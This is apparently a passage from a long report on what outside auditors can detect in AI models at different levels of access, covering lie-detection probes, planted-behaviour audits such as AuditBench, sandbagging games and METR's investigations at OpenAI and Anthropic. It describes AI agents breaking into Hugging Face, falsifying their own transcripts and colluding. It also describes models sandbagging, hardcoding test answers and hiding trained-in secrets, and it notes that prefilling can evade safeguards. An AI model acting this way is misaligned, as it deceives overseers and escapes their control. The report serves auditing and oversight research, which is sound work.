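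The average scores across the four models, with the largest probe, were:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Those and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Those and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probe scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. Adding the five deeper layers helped very little, as did using more compute, since a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035.

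Raising the probe's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98 would greatly reduce false alarms. If its scores for lies and for honest replies each follow a bell curve with the same spread, an auditor who wants to catch 95% of the lies would have to flag 43% of honest replies at an AUROC of 0.90 and 10% at 0.98. Even at 0.99, the auditor would flag 5% of honest replies, which is about 50 false alarms for each lie caught if one reply in 1,000 is a lie.

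The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. A smaller probe that saw only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. For Mistral, log-probabilities helped about as much as the first hidden layer, and enough data could make up for lacking access to hidden layers. A regulator who set access requirements after testing only Gemma would underestimate what an auditor of Mistral needs.

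This comparison also probably exaggerates the value of hidden layers for detecting lies about facts that an auditor can check. The collection includes a statement for a given model only if that model normally judges it correctly, so a reply in this task is a lie exactly when it is wrong. Anyone who can look up Bishkek could spot the lie from the text, but the probe could not, because it received little more than a scrambled count of the words in the question and the reply. Hidden layers should be more valuable when nobody can check the reply, for instance when a model denies knowing something.

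### Lies of a new kind

Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on three kinds of lie that the probes had not been trained on. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says it does not. In the second, the model picks one option when nobody mentions harm and a different one when someone does. In the third, the model describes itself as the opposite of what it normally claims to be, such as selfish instead of supportive.

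With all the data and all the layers, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an auditor would have to flag 85% of the honest replies to catch 95% of the new lies, which makes the detector almost useless. The table gives each score with the reply text alone, then with all the layers. A dash means the collection had no usable examples for that model.

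| New kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing a dangerous answer | 0.54, 0.56 | 0.41, 0.68 | 0.63, 0.87 | – |
| Picks a different option | 0.41, 0.49 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.74 | – |
| Misdescribes itself | 0.73, 0.81 | – | – | 0.65, 0.79 |

Each of these scores is higher with all the layers than with the text alone. But on the second kind of lie, adding the hidden layers to the log-probabilities lowered Llama's score from 0.57 to 0.49 and Mistral's from 0.56 to 0.47, both about the level of guessing. As the number of transcripts rose from 100 to 3,000, probes with hidden layers got better on familiar lies but slightly worse, on average, on new ones.

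Overfitting is the likely explanation. Hidden layers contain so much detail that a probe can learn features peculiar to its training examples, whereas the log-probability summary has only eight numbers. In the training examples, most honest replies followed an instruction to be truthful and every lie followed an instruction to deceive, so the probe may have partly learned to detect the instruction. On Llama, the probe transferred best to the third kind of lie, where the model's instructions can also tell it to lie.

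Deployers worry mostly about lies that nobody instructed the model to tell. If an auditor reports that a lie detector scored 0.99, the hospital should ask which kinds of lies the detector learned from and whether the auditor tested it on any others. A single score on familiar kinds of lies is weak evidence of how well the detector catches other kinds, whatever access the auditor had to the model.

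### How far the results carry

The three tasks depend on different information. Measuring a fairness gap requires the model's decisions. Detecting a falsified answer requires information about how the response matches the input, and a bare decision preserves almost none of it. Detecting a lie depends on what the model would otherwise have answered, which the text may not reveal. Before asking for deeper access, an auditor can therefore check whether models that differ on the claim being audited could still produce the same outputs. If they could, more queries won't help.

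This reasoning is a safer guide than the exact figures. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data. The third used real language models, but only tested one-turn replies to benchmark questions. In all three, the probes were trained on hundreds of models or transcripts with known answers, which an auditor of a new commercial model may not have. The probes also didn't choose each question based on the last answer, as a human auditor would.

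Goyal and colleagues point out that each score is a lower bound, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The measured benefit of access, however, could be too high or too low. The true benefit of hidden layers is smaller than the table suggests if better methods mainly help auditors who see only text, as a fact-checker would in the Bishkek case, and larger if they mainly help auditors who see activations. The study also left out gradients, weights and fine-tuning, which auditors use to search for unknown behaviour.

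Even so, the idea of an exchange rate is useful in negotiations. A developer who refuses to open all of a model's layers might agree to open one, and one was nearly enough for familiar lies. For the probes, the researchers averaged that layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them from 5,120–8,192 numbers to 256. The developer could compute those 256 numbers on its own servers and send nothing else, which would reveal much less than the raw activations.

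### Why providers restrict log-probabilities

Output probabilities can reveal a model's size, as Charnock and colleagues warn, because of how the model's last step works. In Llama 3.3 70B, that step multiplies 8,192 numbers by a fixed table to produce more than 100,000 logits. The resulting lists of logits can differ in at most 8,192 independent directions, however varied the prompts are. Someone who collected enough complete lists could count those directions and learn the width of the model's layers, which a developer may regard as a trade secret.

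Log-probabilities also make a model easier to copy, because a student model learns more from each example. A competitor's student trained on model C's label and the figures of 51% and 46% learns that model C almost labeled the message routine, not only that it chose urgent. Log-probabilities can also help someone get around a safeguard by showing which rewording brought the model closer to complying.

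Withholding the numbers slows these efforts but doesn't prevent them. Goyal and colleagues cite researchers who trained smaller models on a frontier model's text alone. Providers can also reveal only some of the numbers. OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to its reference page *Create chat completion*, which is plenty for a tool with three labels. The hospital's 740 one-token answers would also be far too few to count 8,192 directions, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse this customer.

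### Which services return them

OpenAI's most capable models don't return log-probabilities, but some of its cheaper ones can. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The guide doesn't explain the restriction or cover GPT-6.2.

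OpenAI's rule for when its models return log-probabilities has changed over time, and the service hasn't always followed it reliably. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user says reasoning models have lacked log-probabilities since the first one, o1-preview. Users in a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, but requests for two or more alternative tokens caused server errors on several of the models.

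On other services, too, the availability of log-probabilities varies by model. Users of Google's API reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that Gemini 2.0 Flash did not supply them, but Google has released several generations since, so the report is weak evidence about Gemini 4. With an open-weight model, the hospital can get log-probabilities and every hidden layer by running the model on its own computers. If it rents the same model from a host, it gets only what the host chooses to return. Sending one test request with the exact model and settings is a faster way to check what is available than reading most documentation. The test is worth repeating after every update, especially if the hospital also uses log-probabilities to track changes in the served model.

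A hospital that turns off a model's reasoning to get log-probabilities has changed the tool and has to test it again. Turning reasoning off may still be the better choice, even if it makes the model less accurate. Suppose the model sorts 93% of messages correctly with reasoning and 89% without it, and nurses have time to check one message in ten. With reasoning on and no usable confidence scores, they check a random tenth, and 6.3% of messages still end up with the wrong label. With reasoning off, they check the tenth with the lowest confidence scores. If those messages contain 60% of the model's errors, only 4.4% of all messages end up with the wrong label. The hospital can use messages its nurses have already labelled to estimate what share of the errors this check would catch.

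## Does deeper access help find hidden behaviour?

In each audit that Goyal and colleagues simulated, the auditor knew what to look for, such as whether a reply was a lie. An auditor searching for hidden behaviour has to guess what the behaviour might be before testing for it.

Two studies of the same small model show how much it helps to know what to look for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained Google's Gemma 2 to answer as though the user were a woman, while denying that it knew the user's gender. They told their auditor, another language model, that the secret was the user's gender. With the best methods, the auditor guessed the gender correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for any difference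 between the trained model and the original, using ordinary prompts and no hint about gender. Neither of their two methods revealed the assumption. Both showed that the trained model gave shorter and less detailed answers, which was true but only a side effect of the training.

Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption never appeared in the answers they had collected, so nobody could have found it by reading those answers. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

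### Planting a behaviour to see who finds it

Nobody can count how many hidden behaviours that arise naturally are missed by auditors, so researchers plant their own. They train a model to do something odd or harmful, confirm that it does, and usually train it not to admit this. They then give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it with each set of tools.

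Goyal and colleagues report that in an early game of this kind, a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone helped.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared many more tools. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, which made 56 models. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, acted as the investigator. In each run, it questioned one model and then made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. It did 16 runs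 on every model with each set of tools.

The investigator could always chat with the model, set its system prompt and hold long conversations, which is about what most commercial APIs allow. In most runs it also had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | What it does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | Gives the model plain text to continue, outside any chat | 58.0% |
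| User's turn, in batches | Makes the model write what the user would say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | Writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without batches | The investigator writes each input itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Describes 50 suspicious conversations from an automated audit | 30.9% |
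| Honesty steering | Changes the model's activations to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. In the batch versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the tool returns all the answers at once. These tools probably work because a model learns to hide a behaviour when replying to a user, but may not hide it when writing other kinds of text. For example, when the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to test how the models treated staff from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that look inside the model helped with this behaviour.

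### What the internal tools added

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five internal tools of four types:

- A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many separate features, each with a short label such as a topic.
- The logit lens shows which words a middle layer's activations already point towards.
- An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in plain words.
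- Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations. One version pushed the model towards honesty and another towards confession.

How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Some models learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to confess, some more strongly than others.

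| The model learned from | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat alone | Text completion, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | Up 6.7 points | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Lighter | Almost none | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

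The averages include honesty steering, which worsened results overall, so they understate how well the better internal tools performed. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific laws. On one model, ordinary chat found it in 1 of 16 runs, the sparse autoencoder in 8 and the activation oracle in 14. But text completion and prefilling in batches each found it in 15.

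The last row of the table is the most worrying for a deployer, because nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than ordinary chat on those models. Nobody knows which row a commercial model with a hidden behaviour would most resemble.

### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that produced good evidence often failed to help the investigator, for three main reasons.

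The investigator sometimes made little use of the tool it was given. It never tried text completion without batches in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it had prefilling, it often started the model's response with words the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools produced false leads. Models under honesty steering often confessed to misconduct they had never learned, and the investigator spent its time on those confessions. Summaries of automated conversations also distracted the investigator, which asked about a third as many questions of its own when it had them.

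The investigator also failed to guess the right behaviour from the evidence it had. One model, when it couldn't solve a programming problem, wrote code that gave the expected answers to the test cases and presented it as a real solution. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating.

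These failures mean that AuditBench partly measures Claude Haiku 4.5's skill as an investigator. A more capable model or an experienced person might get more from the same activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as AI investigators improve. For now, a deployer who reads that an auditor "had access to activations" should ask which leads came from the activations and how the auditor followed them up.

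### Control over the model's text

Cywiński and colleagues also found that controlling the model's text worked better than examining its internals. They planted three kinds of secret: the user's gender, a secret word that the model hinted at, and a coded instruction that the model obeyed but would not explain. Their auditor began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model finish. Starting the reply this way, or making the model write the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the coded instruction. These methods worked much less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

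The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the activations may contain no trace of the secret. So an auditor with internal access still needs to find prompts that make the model use the secret.

These text tools count as query access, but an ordinary customer may not have them. Cywiński and colleagues describe the option to continue a half-written user message as non-standard. A hospital limited to ordinary chat can therefore expect results closer to AuditBench's 35.5% than to its 58.0%. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls everything the model reads and can use all these tools. For a closed model, the hospital can find out whether these tools are available by asking the service to continue a reply the hospital has begun, and then to continue plain text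 outside a chat.

A developer has good reason to withhold these options from the public, because prefilling is also a common way to get around safeguards. It has less reason to refuse a vetted auditor, who would see only text, so the weights and activations would stay secret.

### When a model hides what it can do

A model is sandbagging when it hides its true abilities in a test. This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score can lead a developer to release a model with fewer safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their real ability on some tests. The other three did not sandbag, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four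 people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

The auditors had the weights from the start. In the first phase they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying lie detectors to the activations, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbaggers.

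The internal evidence on Cedar had supported the correct conclusion. The lie detectors gave it high scores across many tests, at two different layers. But the detectors also reacted to the double negatives in other models, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the scores. The auditors relied mainly on prompting, and honest models sometimes improved more than Cedar did when the prompt changed.

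In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained a model on one correct answer to a test question, then measured how much its score on the whole test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tests, and the auditors now identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one honest model, but became less sure about the other sandbagger, which they had flagged in the first phase. They ended with two of the five models classified correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

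They had run out of time to train the second sandbagger on the test where it underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues did this after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training on a single example therefore restored the hidden performance of both sandbaggers. It also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by ten points, so a rise alone doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

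In a test of dangerous abilities, it may not matter much whether a model was sandbagging or lacked practice. The tester wants to know the most the model can do, and in either case its score after training is a better estimate of that than its score before. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task for this reason. A deployer who reads that a model scored low on such a test should ask whether the testers trained it on the task first.

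The game had one team of auditors and only a few models, so its success rates could easily have been different. In an easier trial game, with five other models and 40 person-hours, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the honest models. The training result is also uncertain, because training might work less well on a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

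An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for what changed, which narrows the search. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with activations, in three steps:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and record the activations of a middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage.
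2. Subtract the old version's activations from the new version's, and average the differences.
3. Translate the average difference into words. Also add it to the new model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.

They tried this on 33 models with planted behaviours. An AI investigator with these results and five prompts of its own identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best investigator without these results identified it for 39%, using 50 prompts. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the experiments on subliminal learning, and the difference in activations translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty".

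This is the strongest result in favour of internal access among these experiments, but it may not apply to large commercial models. Minder and colleagues found that the traces came from training on one narrow subject. The kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left almost none. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training data also hid most of the traces.

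A vendor's triage model trained on 50,000 sorted messages would be a narrow case, though. An auditor with its weights could compare its activations with those of the open model it was built from. The comparison would certainly reveal that the model was trained for medical triage, which the auditor would already know. It might also reveal something the vendor didn't intend, such as a bias towards one drug, but Minder and colleagues did not test whether the comparison can detect a faint theme alongside an obvious one.

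Kempf and colleagues compared versions of a model using only their answers. In one of their methods, both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and software groups the descriptions into patterns. The researchers then check the patterns on 500 new prompts. This method revealed changes in a preview release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. For example, 13.9% of the preview's answers contained a table, compared with 0.7% for the stable version.

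The hospital could use this method when the model's developer announces an update. The tests for a changed model can show that something is different, and this method describes the difference. It would work best if the hospital used its own messages and asked the model to explain each label, because labels alone would give the method little to describe.

### Planted biases in medical models

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of a small Llama model to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's biased answers and had 15 turns to work out the pattern. Each use of an internal tool counted as two turns.

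Across 163 models, the auditor did best on race and worst on age. All three internal tools helped with race. On age, honesty steering lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

How often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning was the best predictor of whether an auditor could succeed without internal tools (correlation 0.79). The hospital can therefore ask the model to explain its answers and have a nurse read a few hundred of the explanations. If one says that an Asian patient needs a lower dose, the hospital has a possible bias to investigate, but the model may be biased even if its explanations never mention race.

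Many such biases are also easy to guess. The hospital can list age, sex, race, language and type of insurance without any auditor's help, write pairs of messages that differ in only one of these, and compare the labels. Wang and colleagues used such pairs to confirm that their models had learned the biases. The hospital needs an open-ended search only for biases that are not on its list.

### Reports that cite irrelevant evidence

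A deployer usually sees an auditor's report, not the model activations behind it. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Yoo (2026) tested whether evidence from inside a model improves such reports. A small language model wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy. For each report, it received notes and quotations from the passage, readings from inside another small model that had processed the passage, or both. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

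Reports based on internal readings alone were almost as correct as those based on quotations, but much less closely tied to the passage (3.25 against 4.52). Reports that used both scored slightly higher for usefulness than those based on quotations alone, but misused more evidence.

Yoo then supplied internal readings that belonged to a different passage. The reports cited these irrelevant readings almost as often as the right ones. Of the 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse of evidence, and only three of those included a warning that the evidence was weak. The writer had drawn its conclusions from the passage, and citing the readings only made them look better supported.

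The writer was a much weaker model than a professional auditor would use, and the passage always contained the answer. In a search for hidden behaviour no such text exists, so irrelevant readings could lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. An auditor can guard against this by applying the same tool to a model that doesn't have the behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues did this with the original versions of their models. For the secret word and the gender, the readings didn't help the auditor, which is good evidence that the useful readings came from the secrets. A deployer can ask whether an auditor ran a similar check.

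### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

These results conflict, partly because the researchers planted the behaviours in different ways. Internal tools clearly worked best in Minder and colleagues' study, helped less than text tools in Cywiński and colleagues' study, and ranged from useful to harmful in AuditBench and in the medical models.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves clear traces. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues found internal tools very effective on the secret word, but most of that advantage disappeared when they mixed ordinary conversations into the training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) doubt that current planted models are good stand-ins for real ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, they compared seven training methods on 61 small models and found that the more realistic methods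 often produced models that internal tools read less well. Wang and colleagues found mixed results. Models with the race bias revealed more of it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while models with the gender bias revealed less of it when they had kept more of their conversational skill.

Natural behaviours may also be easier to find. AuditBench trained its models to resist questioning, but a model that picks up a behaviour by accident may have had no such training. A model that decides to underperform might say so in its reasoning, as Taylor and colleagues note, although it might instead adapt to the auditor's methods.

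AuditBench gives the investigator another advantage that a real auditor lacks, because it knows that all 56 models have a planted behaviour. It also gets ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones, so the 58.0% doesn't measure how often it would flag a model that has no hidden behaviour. The sandbagging game included models that were not sandbagging, and most of the errors came from wrongly flagging them.

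A clean report from a search of this kind is only modest evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, even if the auditor never reports a behaviour that isn't there. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour. If the auditor would find it 58% of the time, a clean report lowers that chance to about 4.5%. At a 22% detection rate, the average across all tools for AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%.

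Repeating the same search adds less than these figures suggest, because the successes are concentrated on certain behaviours. Ordinary chat revealed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but almost never revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. A second search is therefore usually more useful if it uses a different tool. A deployer choosing an auditor can ask which tools it combines, how often those tools have found planted behaviours in models trained in several ways, and how often they have flagged a model with nothing planted in it.

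## What do evaluators inside the company learn that outsiders cannot?

An audit for hidden behaviour examines the model as it is now. However good its tools, it can't show what earlier versions did during training, or how the developer's staff reacted when something went wrong. Those facts are in the developer's records and in its employees' memories. Four kinds of claim depend mainly on them:

- What models did during training and internal use. Developers run their own agents before outsiders can query them, and some models never go on sale. If an unreleased model misbehaved badly, testing the product may not reveal it.
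- How much the developer monitors. An outsider can't tell whether a developer's monitoring software reads every internal run or one in fifty, or what it misses.
- How the developer handles incidents. The model's answers don't show when staff first noticed a problem, whom they told, or whether they fixed the cause.
- How fast internal research is moving. This depends on the scores of unreleased models, on computing power and on how staff use AI.

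The hospital doesn't need these records to answer most of its questions, such as what the error rate on dialect is. But it also wanted to know whether the model has tendencies that would appear only after launch, and a developer that has used the model internally for months may already have seen some.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most capable models, has done much of the evaluation inside developers so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models, including their unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to The Decoder, the report documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major companies. METR also lists two three-week attempts to defeat companies' internal monitoring, one at Anthropic, published in March, and one at OpenAI, published in October.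 Both found new vulnerabilities. An outsider could not have run either test, because customers cannot send anything to a system that monitors a company's own agents.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did the work, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had permission to answer seven questions:

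1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI also use them internally?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal it?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

Everything else was out of scope, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The team also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or the planned repairs. OpenAI chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July. It says its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The investigation could therefore explain the attack on Hugging Face, but it did not establish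 most of what a customer would need to know to judge whether something similar could happen again.

Within that scope, OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth. But the team could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each dataset.

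The investigators could not query the model behind most of the attack, an internal one that OpenAI had also shut off from its own researchers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could read what the main model had done, but they could not change its instructions and run it again to test an explanation.

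OpenAI had offered two days, and the extra four made a large difference. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the main message board. The team learned only then that a term they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was an agent's name.

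They also checked whether they had all the relevant transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. If agents outside the transcripts had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no match. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check would not expose a developer that had removed the same agents from both.

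Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. METR treats this reliance on the model as a serious limitation. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

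### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

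OpenAI had earlier said publicly, according to a July report in The Decoder, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. But many of the agents already had their answers, so guarding the solutions better, as a reader of that account would probably have recommended, would not have removed the motive. Hugging Face could learn from its own logs what happened to its servers, but the evidence about the agents' reasons was in OpenAI's transcripts.

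Some agents also tried to falsify those transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in the data expressed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% succeeded in places, making the log show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Developer records are good evidence only if the models can't alter them. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as they protect their security systems.

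OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say that, apart from redactions the public report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

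### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its other large investigation this year, METR examined how fast Anthropic is improving its models and how much of that speed comes from AI. Outsiders can plot the scores of released models, but a company may hold a model back for months, and outsiders can't tell from the scores how much of the research was done by people and how much by AI.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October with a staff of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and surveys of employees. They also interviewed about 15 people. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal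 systems or unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. These are the figures that Bot Mutiny reports:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
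| 95% confidence interval for it | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 or 3 times |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. The data came mostly from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work, including much of what a hospital does, may be slower.

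The estimate still matters to a deployer. If Anthropic now makes two years' worth of its former progress in one year, a hospital that changes models annually should expect each new model to differ from the last as much as models two years apart used to, and should rely less on last year's tests.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Most of the evidence behind METR's estimate is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. The report includes a table of the important evidence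 METR could and could not discuss.

This table is more useful than an ordinary redaction because it shows readers which conclusions they have to take on trust. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An outside statistician could not repeat this step, and might have weighed the evidence differently.

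OpenAI and Anthropic had almost the same right to redact, but the public saw much more of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack than about the pace of Anthropic's research. A deployer therefore can't tell from the redaction terms how much evidence a report contains.

### Below two, or about two

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would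 have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, so a reader would have concluded too confidently that the acceleration was below two. The uncertainty mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

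The same can happen with a figure that matters more to the hospital. Suppose a developer's model card says that fewer than 5% of urgent messages get the wrong label, and its internal report gives 4.9%, plus or minus two points. The card is accurate, but a hospital that can tolerate at most 5% would want to see the internal report.

An evaluator doesn't always need secret data to find a fault. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey, including its sample size and the detail and framing of its questions. Any competent reader could criticise these if the developer published the survey in full.

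### Evaluators with a place in the company

Both of METR's investigations were single projects. In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers called for a more lasting arrangement, in which outside evaluators work within a company and have much the same access as its employees. These are embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced their first agreements:

| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
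|---|---|---|
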